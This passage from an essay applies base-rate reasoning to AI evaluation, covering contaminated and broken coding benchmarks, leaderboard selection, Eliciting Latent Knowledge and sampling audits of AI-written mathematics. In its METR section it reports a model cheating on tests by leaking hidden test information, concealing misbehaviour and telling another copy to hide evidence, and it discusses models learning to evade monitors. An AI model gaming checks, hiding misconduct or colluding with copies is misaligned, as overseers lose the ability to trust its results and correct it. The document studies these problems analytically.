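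Applying the argument to AI systems also introduces a gap, because the test covers only checkable claims and people most want a conclusion about uncheckable ones. Even for the kind of claims the test covers, passing it may give very little reason to trust the system.

### What does a pass show?

Suppose developers have built 1,000 candidate systems, of which 100 are reliable, and that 95 of these pass a test. If 30% of the 900 unreliable systems also pass, there are 270 more passes. Only 95 of the 365 systems that passed are reliable, or 26%. If just 5% of the unreliable systems pass, there are 45 more passes instead of 270, and a system that passed has a 68% chance of being reliable. The table adds three other cases:

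| Reliable systems that pass | Unreliable systems that pass (k) | Passes by reliable systems | Passes by unreliable systems | Chance that a system that passed is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 95 | 270 | 26% |
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9 | 91% |
| 60% | 5% | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| 60% | 30% | 60 | 270 | 18% |

Changing k makes the most difference. If k is 5%, a test that wrongly fails 40% of the reliable systems lowers the last figure only from 68% to 57%. The success rate of true theories made just as little difference.

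Even the test in the top row is useful for rejecting systems. Of the systems that fail it, 5 are reliable and 630 are unreliable, so a system that fails has less than a 1% chance of being reliable.

An unreliable system could pass a test by luck, but a long test makes this rare unless the system is nearly reliable. Suppose reliable means right at least 95% of the time, and the test has 100 independent questions with a pass mark of 95. A system that is right 94% of the time will pass about 44% of the time. That counts as a false success, but trusting such a system would do little harm. A system that is right 80% of the time will pass only about once in 50,000 attempts.

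If bad systems passed tests only by luck, developers could make k for those systems as small as they liked by adding questions. But longer tests don't help much when a system has seen the answers, when the tests are faulty, when the system cheats, or when its developer reports only the best of many results.

### Questions the system has seen before

Developers have widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, to measure how well AI models write software. The problems come from bugs reported and fixed in 12 open-source projects. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described two faults in the benchmark that affect the two pass rates in opposite directions.

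The first fault is that models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name.

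OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each problem, adapting its approach over 15 turns. The models were GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For at least some problems, each could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement word for word. OpenAI also found evidence that models whose training data included a problem were more likely to solve it.

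Such a success isn't novel in Musgrave's sense, because the model may be reproducing a fix from its training data. Unreliable programmers can then pass, which raises k. OpenAI's results show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not what share of their scores came from memory, so we can't tell from them how much k rises.

The second fault is that some tests reject correct answers, which lowers the pass rate of good systems. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required details missing from the problem statement, such as a function named `get_annotation`, while others checked for features unrelated to the reported bug. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems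 that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be more common.

Together, the two faults make a pass weaker evidence of reliability than either does alone. In the second row of the table, a pass means a 68% chance that the system is reliable. If faulty tests reduced the pass rate of reliable systems to 80% and exposure to the answers raised k to 20%, that chance would fall to 31%. A fault that fails honest programmers also gives an advantage to a model that has seen the original fix, because the model will know about the unmentioned function.

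OpenAI stopped reporting results on this benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public problems. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of those were also broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Some faults again made correct answers fail. Others let incomplete answers pass because the tests covered too little of what the problem required. Human reviewers chose low test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the problems, and a review led by AI agents did so in 4.1%.

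The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that solved every sound problem and no broken ones would score 70%. At least 10 percentage points of the top score must therefore come from broken problems. Some of those passes may still be good work, but the score alone is not enough to identify them.

### Systems that cheat

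Unlike a theory, which makes the same predictions whether or not anyone is testing it, an AI system can look for a way around the test. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, met this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

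METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and its estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated those attempts:

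| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success raises k, because a model can then pass a task without being able to do it. Counting it as failure may be too harsh, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. Under all three choices, cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success.

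METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Once the test result became uninformative, METR relied on what it would have expected from similar systems, much as a doctor with an unreliable test relies on how common the disease is.

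METR's report also says that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, which matters more directly for trust. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR was partly reassured that people had caught this, because it suggested that they would also notice something worse. But it said it might worry more if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

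Suppose the test is whether monitors observe any misconduct. Honest systems nearly always pass, but so do dishonest systems that hide their misconduct well. If developers respond to each discovery by training the system until the monitors find nothing, k may rise as the record improves, which is unusual for a base-rate problem. METR cites OpenAI's decision not to train against its model's written reasoning as a useful precaution, because it reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

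OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The best of many variants

Developers can also produce a misleading success without any fault in the test or the system. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. In the period before Llama 4's release, Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and Google tested 10.

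Each score combines a model's real quality with some chance variation in who voted and what they asked. A developer that publishes the highest of several scores will tend to pick one that chance has raised, so the published score is too high on average, even if all the variants are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though that larger gap may include a real difference in quality.

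Several of these researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their opinion of their rivals.

The effect on k can be large. Suppose that each variant of an unreliable system has a 5% chance of passing a test, that each variant of a reliable one has a 95% chance, and that these chances are independent. A developer tests several variants, all reliable or all unreliable, and announces a pass if any of them succeeds. As before, 10% of developers have a reliable system:

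| Variants tested | Chance that at least one unreliable variant passes | Chance that a system with an announced pass is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 68% |
| 2 | 10% | 53% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 27 | 75% | 13% |

The strength of the evidence from a pass depends on how many variants were tested, just as the strength of the evidence from a win in Dawid and Hartmann's lottery depends on how many tickets there were. A reader who sees one announced pass will assume the first row of the table applies, but the correct row may be closer to the last. The table probably exaggerates the effect for real variants, because versions of the same model tend to succeed or fail on the same questions. The more similar their results are, the less a developer gains from testing another version.

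A developer with several good variants has to choose among them somehow, and doing so is not dishonest in itself, but it is a mistake to treat the score that decided the choice as if it came from a single attempt. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every score and limit the number of private variants, perhaps to three at a time. A developer could also give the winning variant a fresh test and report the result whatever it is. In the example, this would lower the false-success rate for the reported test back to 5%.

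Private testing also gives developers training data, because each variant collects users' questions. Singh and colleagues trained models on data mixtures with increasing shares of Arena data, from zero to 70%. The models' win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but they improved little on other tasks. A developer's model may therefore score highly because the developer knows what Arena users ask, rather than because the model is generally better.

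*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and suggests that such leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to a typical user, not how well a model performs in long and consequential tasks. Singh and colleagues' findings don't establish this, since they concern who gets to test and how often. But it is plausible wherever voters can't check the answers, because a confident error can then win as easily as a correct answer. In that case, k for reliability would be high even if every developer submitted one model and published its score.

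## Can enough successes make the base rate unnecessary?

A tester who has dealt with leaked answers, cheating and private variants can keep asking an AI system new questions. A long enough record eventually outweighs whatever anyone believed about the system beforehand, but only for questions like those in the test. People most want a reason to trust the system where they can't test it.

### Theories with several successes

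In *Does the miracle argument embody a base rate fallacy?*, Menke (2014) accepts that the base-rate objection defeats an argument from the success of one particular theory. He thinks realists should instead explain how successful predictions are distributed among competing theories, separating theories with one successful prediction from those with two or more.

Suppose that each of 1,000 theories in a field makes two predictions. A true theory gets both right, and a false one has a 5% chance of getting each right by luck:

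| True theories, in every 1,000 | Theories with two successes | Theories with one success | Theories with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3 | 95 | about 902 |
| 100 | 102 | 86 | 812 |

If historians found 102 theories with two successes, luck could account for only two or three of them, so about 100 would be true. Menke points out that the pattern of lucky successes doesn't depend on the base rate. In both rows, 38 false theories succeed just once for every one that succeeds twice. A realist can estimate how many theories are true from the difference between this pattern and the one historians find. In this example she could even work out the false-success rate, k, which Dawid and Hartmann had to assume. Any theory that fails at least once must be false, and a k of 5% would produce the ratio of 86 single successes to 812 double failures.

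The calculation assumes that a false theory's first success makes its second no more likely. That assumption is wrong if the theory is right about the part that produces its predictions, as Fresnel's may have been. Such a theory will succeed repeatedly, and the realist will count it among the 100 true ones. Boge doubts Menke's advice in *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, which discusses the rival models of the nucleus. If models that contradict one another can each make several correct predictions, some false models have several successes.

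Dawid and Hartmann objected that a single theory makes only the predictions it implies. A realist can't answer this by dividing one impressive success into several smaller ones. Two independent successes, each with a 1 in 100 chance if the theory is false, are as strong evidence as one success with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The objection is a good answer to someone who relies on a single theory's record. It is less fair to Menke, whose comparison uses a whole population of competing theories and so includes some of the frequency information that Dawid and Hartmann ask for.

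### Asking another question

A tester can keep asking an AI system new questions for as long as she can find out the correct answers, so a single system can provide the open-ended series of tests that a single theory lacks.

Suppose two people want to estimate a system's accuracy, meaning the share of questions of some kind that it answers correctly. One starts with a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally probable. If the system gets *s* out of *n* questions right, her estimate is:

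(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century. It gives the estimate she would reach by simple counting if she had already seen one right answer and one wrong one. The other person is a sceptic, who begins as if she had seen one right answer and nine wrong ones, so her estimate is (s + 1) / (n + 10). The table shows what happens if the system gets 95% of the questions right:

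| Questions asked | Right answers | Estimate from a uniform prior | Sceptic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 20 | 19 | 91% | 67% |
| 100 | 95 | 94% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 94% |

The two people started with different priors, but after 1,000 questions the difference hardly matters. Nyström points out that the prior still has a strong influence in a small sample, as it does here after 20 questions. The sceptic would have been unable to learn the true accuracy only if she had given it a prior probability of zero.

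If a system has made no mistakes in n answers, the rule of succession puts the chance that its next answer is right at (n + 1) / (n + 2). After 50 right answers in a row, that chance is 51/52, or about 98%.

### The 3/n bound

Testers who don't want to choose a prior can calculate a bound on the error rate instead. If a system makes mistakes at a rate *p*, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it answers *n* questions without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can look for the error rate at which this chance is only 5%:

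(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Fifty answers without a mistake give a bound of about 6%. The tester needs 300 such answers for a bound of 1%, and 3,000 for 0.1%.

The bound means that a system with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. Concluding from this that the error rate is 95% likely to be below the bound reverses a conditional probability, as the doctors did when they answered 95%. Suppose that 1 system in 1,000 never makes a mistake on some kind of question, and that the other 999 are wrong 6% of the time. About 45 of those 999 will answer 50 questions in a row correctly. A system with a clean record then has only about a 2% chance of being the flawless one, which is similar to the chance that the patient who tested positive has the disease.

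Here, however, the tester can keep asking questions. After 100 questions, only about two of the flawed systems still have a clean record, so the chance that a system with such a record is flawless rises to about 33%. After 200 questions, it is over 99%. Repeated testing has overcome a base rate of 1 in 1,000, and the tester didn't need to know that rate precisely.

### When the test would take too long

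Testing becomes impractical if the error rate has to be extremely low. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers software whose failure could kill people. The most frequently quoted requirement at the time was for civil airliners: fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, though it formally excluded software faults. That requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

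Suppose a program has run for *t* hours without failing. If an observer had no opinion about its failure rate beforehand, which Littlewood and Strigini represent by treating all rates as equally probable, the chance that it runs for another *u* hours without failing is:

t / (t + u)

When *u* equals *t*, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give only even odds of another thousand without failure. To have even odds of a billion, the observer would need to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to about 114 years.

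An observer could reach the same confidence sooner by starting with a more favourable prior. Littlewood and Strigini asked what prior an observer would need to give a program a 50% chance of surviving a million hours after a test of only 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, the observer must give it a 46% chance before the test, and the test raises this to 50%. Nearly all the observer's confidence comes from the prior, so it is only as well justified as the prior.

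Experience with the method used to develop the program may be one such reason, but Littlewood and Strigini show that it usually isn't enough. If all five programs developed with a method have been highly dependable, the rule of succession gives only a 6/7 (86%) chance that the next one will be too.

Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less as testing continues, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving the rare ones. For one command-and-control program, making the average time to the next failure about 3.6 times as long took nearly 12 times as much total testing. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again. The same problem arises when developers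 release a new version of an AI system, because the old version's record may not apply to it.

These limits matter less for an AI system that only needs to be right 99% of the time. Testers can ask it thousands of questions, and the 3/n bound requires 300 correct answers without a mistake. But if a system answers a million questions a day and a single mistake could be disastrous, people may want an error rate below one in a million. Showing this would take three million checked answers without a mistake. Conservative Bayesian inference, which requires specifying only part of a prior, can make better use of a clean record, but it can't replace the missing tests.

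Littlewood and Strigini also warn that the test cases must be statistically representative of how people will use the software. When they wrote, nobody could test a program in one environment and reliably predict how often it would fail in another. Someone who trusts an AI system's uncheckable answers because its checkable ones were right is making the same kind of prediction.

### Three kinds of system

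Suppose a new AI system could be one of three kinds. A generally reliable system is right 99% of the time, whether or not people can check its answers. A selectively reliable system is right 99% of the time on checkable questions but not on uncheckable ones. An unreliable system is right only 70% of the time even on checkable questions. Before any tests, we give the three kinds probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

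The system then answers 50 checkable questions correctly. Either kind of reliable system would do this with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6. For an unreliable system the probability is 0.7⁵⁰, or about 2 in 100 million. To update, we multiply each prior by the corresponding probability and divide by the total:

| Checkable questions answered, all correctly | Generally reliable | Selectively reliable | Unreliable |
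|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 59% | 21% |
| 10 | 24% | 72% | 4% |
| 20 | 25% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 25% | 75% | about 1 in 22 million |

Fifty successes almost rule out the unreliable system, but the odds of a generally reliable system to a selectively reliable one stay at 1 to 3. Both kinds are equally likely to succeed on checkable questions, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and no number of such successes can change the odds.

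The successes raise the probability that the system is generally reliable from 10% to 25%, and the probability that it is selectively reliable from 30% to 75%. More successes cannot raise the probability of general reliability above 25%, because 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) is 25%.

Two people can therefore look at the same long record and disagree indefinitely about how the system does on uncheckable questions. Suppose a selectively reliable system is right about only half of those questions. Someone who starts with the priors in the table will come to expect the system they are judging to be right about 62% of them. Someone who swaps the first two priors, giving 0.3 to general reliability and 0.1 to selective reliability, will expect 87%. Both will expect 99% on checkable questions. More tests bring people closer to agreement on the kind of question tested, but not on uncheckable questions.

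A repeated blood test can have the same weakness. If a false positive comes from a random lab error, a second test will probably correct it. But if the patient's blood contains a harmless substance that triggers the test, she will test positive every time. The doctor would then learn little more from a hundred positive results than from the first few.

The two kinds of reliable system might never perform equally well on checkable questions, and even a small difference would eventually let us tell them apart. If selectively reliable systems were right 98% of the time instead of 99%, about 325 correct answers in a row would change the odds from 3 to 1 against general reliability to 9 to 1 in favour. The argument therefore depends on whether a selectively reliable system could match a generally reliable one wherever people check.

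### What the system knows and what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes how training could produce such a system. In its example, an AI system operates a vault containing a diamond. The system's predictor calculates what the vault's camera will show if the system takes a certain series of actions. People then choose the actions whose predicted video looks good.

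Some actions might lead to a thief taking the diamond and tampering with the camera so that it still shows one. To predict this video correctly, the predictor has to somehow account for the tampering. The information people need is therefore somewhere in its calculations, even though the video doesn't reveal it.

Developers might try to extract this information by training a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator converts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. The human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe.

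If people never make mistakes on the training cases, the two reporters give identical answers there, so their scores don't favour either one. But when the tampering is too clever for people to detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond has gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. In the terms of the earlier example, the direct translator is generally reliable and the human simulator is selectively reliable.

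Mistakes by the people who mark the answers would make matters worse. The human simulator would reproduce those mistakes and get credit for them, while the direct translator would lose marks for being right. Suppose the direct translator matches the official answers 98% of the time and the human simulator 99%. A longer run of matching answers would then make the reporter less trustworthy. After 325 in a row, the odds that it is the direct translator would fall from 1:3 to about 1:81.

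Christiano and colleagues considered training the reporter on harder cases. For example, a trusted person could tamper with the camera in a way that other people would miss, and then supply the correct answer. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would get such cases wrong. But a reporter that simulated a more thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person might think of, would get them right and still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands. Experiments that reveal withheld answers can rule out some selectively reliable systems, but perhaps not all.

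None of this shows that selectively reliable systems are common. Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that would work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find a single plausible counterexample. They say it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would produce. Their argument is a reason to give selective reliability some probability, but not a reason to choose 0.3 over 0.03.

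### Why would accuracy change where checking stops?

Realists have a similar problem with theories that are empirically adequate but false, because no series of observations can distinguish them from the true one. Alai argues that we shouldn't expect instruments or methods of inference to stop working on things we can't observe. What we can observe depends on our sense organs, which don't affect how an instrument such as a microscope interacts with the thing it detects.

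A defender of AI systems could say the same about checking. Whether people can check an answer depends on their abilities and resources, so it may seem odd for a system's accuracy to change just where people can no longer check its answers.

But this reply is weaker for AI systems than for microscopes, because human judgement may have determined which answers a system's training rewarded, while human eyesight doesn't affect how light passes through a lens. Even if Alai is right that scientists have no method for finding false theories that predict well, training a system on answers that people approve of could be a method for producing one that is right only where people can check.

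The reply is more convincing when the limits of checking have nothing to do with the system's training. Suppose a system translates 10,000 pages between two widely spoken languages, and an editor has time to check only 200 of them, chosen at random. To be accurate on only those pages, the system would need information about which ones she would choose. Selective reliability is much easier to imagine for medical diagnoses that no doctor can confirm, because a system could have learned in training to give whatever diagnosis doctors would find plausible.

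### Does the simpler hypothesis deserve a higher prior?

Many people will think a prior of 0.3 for selective reliability is too high. "The system is right" is simpler than "the system is right wherever people can check", and we generally prefer simpler hypotheses. Musgrave's scientist prefers her straight line to the infinitely many curves that fit the same measurements. If she considered those curves as plausible as the line, she could never predict anything.

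This reply is reasonable, but it is a claim about priors. If simplicity makes general reliability nine times as probable as selective reliability before the tests, the system has a 90% chance of being generally reliable after a long run of successes, instead of 25%. The successes are the same in both cases, so only the prior explains the difference. Someone who relies on simplicity therefore still needs a base rate, and has to explain why simplicity is a good guide to it.

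It is also unclear which hypothesis is simpler, because a short English sentence may describe a system that is very complicated to build. Christiano and colleagues first suggest that the direct translator might be simpler than the human simulator, because the translator only needs to find each human concept in the predictor's calculations, while the simulator needs a complete model of how people think. If so, developers could favour the direct translator by penalising complexity during training.

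They then give a counterexample. The complexity of the human simulator depends only on the human model it contains, but the direct translator may have to become more complicated as the predictor does. If the predictor represents the room as solid objects, it may be easy to work out from its calculations how many people are there. This is harder if the predictor represents molecules, and harder still if it represents atoms or fields. For a large enough predictor, the human simulator could be simpler than the direct translator, and the preference for simplicity would then favour the wrong reporter.

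The size of the effect depends on how one turns simplicity into a probability. One common method halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra binary digit needed to describe it, so a difference of ten digits changes the odds by a factor of 1,024. The same long record would then make it almost certain that the reporter is honest if the direct translator is ten digits shorter, or that it only says what people would believe if the human simulator is ten digits shorter.

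Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computation time. The direct translator might be faster because it can reuse the work the predictor has done, while the human simulator has to reason through the whole situation as a person would. But this works only if the training questions are hard enough to make that reasoning slow.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could still earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose which of the many situations that fit the video to describe. If the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, this randomized version is also simpler and faster than the direct translator.

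Another approach is to look for evidence other than the system's answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes searching a model's internal activations for patterns that indicate the truth even when its output is false. If such patterns were more likely in a generally reliable system than in a selectively reliable one, finding them would raise the odds that a system is generally rather than selectively reliable.

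## Can checking a sample of an AI system's claims supply the base rate?

People can't tell a system that is right everywhere from one that is right only where they check by looking at its answers to checkable questions, however many it gets right. But people often call a claim uncheckable only because checking it would take too long or cost too much. If they can check a few such claims, chosen at random, they can estimate what share of the rest is true.

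### Checking a few expensive claims

People can check many claims if they have enough time or money. Anyone can check a forecast for next year by waiting a year. A referee may need weeks to work through a long proof, and a laboratory may need longer to determine the structure of a protein.

A few of these checks can be more useful than any number of easy ones. The system that answered 50 checkable questions correctly had a 25% chance of being generally reliable and a 75% chance of being selectively reliable, which would make it right about only half of the uncheckable questions. Suppose experts pick five of its answers to the uncheckable questions at random, spend a few weeks on each, and find that all five are right. The probability of this result is 0.99⁵, or 95%, for a generally reliable system and 0.5⁵, or 3%, for a selectively reliable one. The chance that the system is generally reliable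 therefore rises to 91%. After ten correct answers, it is 99.7%.

If the experts check *n* randomly chosen claims and find that *s* are true, they can use *s*/*n* to estimate the share of all the claims that is true. They don't need a list of the kinds of system there might be. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for samples in which 90% of the claims are true. The method for calculating these intervals captures the true share in about 95% of samples.

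| Claims checked | Claims found true | 95% confidence interval for the share of all claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

The estimate's precision depends on how many claims the experts check and hardly at all on how many the system has made. A sample of 400 is almost as informative about ten million claims as about ten thousand. It is less useful for ruling out rare disasters, since even if all 400 claims are correct, the 3/n bound allows an error rate of up to about 0.75%.

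This share is a base rate for claims, meaning the probability that a claim from the same class is true before considering anything else about it. The share of AI systems that are reliable is a different base rate, which someone deciding whether to believe one answer from one system may not need.

The experts should draw the sample after the system has answered, so that nobody can take special care over the answers that will be checked. They also have to check every claim they draw, because if they drop the ones that are too hard to check, the rest are no longer a random sample.

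### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia is an AI agent that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, checks them and revises them. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, tried it on 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Human experts then graded the answers that had passed the system's own check:

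| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed the system's own check | 212 |
| Answers the experts could grade | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős intended | 13 |

An answer that passed the system's own check therefore had a 31.5% chance of being technically correct, but only a 6.5% chance of settling the intended question. The other 50 technically correct answers proved something different from what Erdős was asking. Anyone who quotes a base rate for claims has to say what counts as a true claim, because here that choice changes the rate by a factor of about five, far more than sampling error would. The 12 answers that the experts couldn't grade matter less. If none of them settled the intended question, the 6.5% would fall to 6.1%, and if all of them did, it would rise to 11.8%.

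We can also use these results to roughly estimate k, the false-success rate of the system's own check. If we leave out the 12 ungraded answers and assume the check never discarded a correct one, then 13 of 688 problems (1.9%) had a correct answer. Of the other 675, 187 produced an answer that passed anyway, so k is about 28%. Passing multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.6, but those odds started very low. If the check did discard some correct answers, the base rate was higher and passing raised the odds by less.

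Only 5 of the 13 solutions seem to be new, down from 6 when the study first appeared, because Feng and colleagues reclassified one as an independent rediscovery. The other 8 already existed in the literature, and Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed "open" because they were obscure rather than difficult. So 6.5% is a reasonable guide to how the same version of Aletheia would do on other neglected problems, but a poor one for famous problems.

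### When people choose what to check

Feng and colleagues had experts look at every answer that passed. More often, people check whichever claims they can, and the result can be very misleading.

Suppose that people have checked 40% of a system's claims and found 95% of those to be right. Of 1,000 claims, they have checked 400 and confirmed 380. They know nothing about the other 600. If all of those are wrong, 380 of the 1,000 claims are right, and if all are right, 980 are. Overall accuracy may lie anywhere from 38% to 98%. In general, if people check a share *c* of the claims and find a share *a* of those to be true, then

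c × a ≤ overall accuracy ≤ c × a + (1 − c)

The gap between the limits is 1 − c, the share of claims that nobody has checked. For a given c, it doesn't depend on how many claims the system has made.

Checking a small random sample of the unchecked claims removes most of the remaining uncertainty. Suppose experts draw 50 of the 600 and find that 35 are right, or 70%. The best estimate for all 1,000 is then 380 + 420 = 800, or 80%, with a confidence interval from about 72% to 87%. The first 400 checks left a range of 60 percentage points, and these 50 random checks reduce it to about 15.

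Checked claims can be more accurate than unchecked ones, because people check what is easy to check, or less accurate, because people also check what looks suspicious. Waiting for outcomes biases the sample too, since short-range forecasts fall due first and an early audit of a forecasting system therefore contains few long-range ones. By the time those fall due, the developer may have replaced the system.

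### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

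If all the Lean proofs are sound, the inequality puts the share of main results that are true between 42% and 100%. The Lean proofs don't show where in that range the figure lies. An incorrect proof can't be completed in Lean unless the formal statement differs from the informal one, and a correct proof may be missing only because nobody finished translating it. So the checked results would all be correct whether the others were mostly right or mostly wrong. Differences between formal and informal statements are a real concern. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, mentions that mathematicians disputed whether the Lean version of an earlier OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, faithfully stated the result it was supposed to prove.

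Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts and revised fourteen others within a day of the release. The withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the papers, but that doesn't show the other 99.6% are right. The figure reflects only errors that had been found, and nobody can read 722 research papers in a day.

All three withdrawals resulted from one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. An auditor should therefore sample families of manuscripts rather than individual manuscripts. A hundred manuscripts from 50 families may provide little more evidence than 50 independent checks.

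Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, later went through 30 of the papers in his own area of number theory. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Even one in seven is well below 42%, though with so few papers that could be chance. If we count all 30, the share of results with Lean proofs must vary a lot between fields, which is another reason not to treat those results as typical.

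Liu describes a more thorough test of eleven OpenAI preprints, each of which claims progress on a central problem. OSVerify, an AI tool that looks for errors in proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in every one, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions survived revision, so all eleven may still be true. Liu is one of the tool's developers, and papers on central problems aren't a random sample of the 722. Still, the result fits the expectation of Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, that most of the manuscripts will turn out to be correct or fixable and that some contain errors, possibly serious ones.

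A random sample would turn that expectation into an estimate. Mathematicians could draw, say, 50 of the 372 families and work on each until they had confirmed it or found a fatal error. This would take a lot of work. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Those checking the sample would have to record a paper like that as undecided, which would widen the range of the estimate, as with Aletheia's 12 ungraded answers.

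The estimate would apply only to what OpenAI chose to publish. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, released the results it judged significant enough. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, a mathematician can't tell how likely the model is to solve a new problem.

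### Can a machine do the checking?

Auditors could check far more claims with a tool such as OSVerify than with a referee. The tool makes mistakes, but auditors can correct for them with the method epidemiologists use for imperfect disease tests, as long as they know the tool's error rates.

Liu reports the tool's results on three sets of proofs that people had already marked as valid or invalid. The tool used a deliberately weak language model and a setting in which it rejected at most 5% of the valid proofs. It caught 84.7% of the invalid proofs for one set of hard problems, but only 58% for research-level problems.

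Suppose a system writes 1,000 research-level proofs, of which 300 are valid. The tool passes 95% of the valid proofs, which is 285, and 42% of the 700 invalid ones, which is 294. That makes 579 passes. With the right error rates, the correction recovers the true share:

(0.579 − 0.42) / (0.95 − 0.42) = 0.30

An auditor who used the error rates from the other set of problems would get a very different result:

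(0.579 − 0.153) / (0.95 − 0.153) = 0.53

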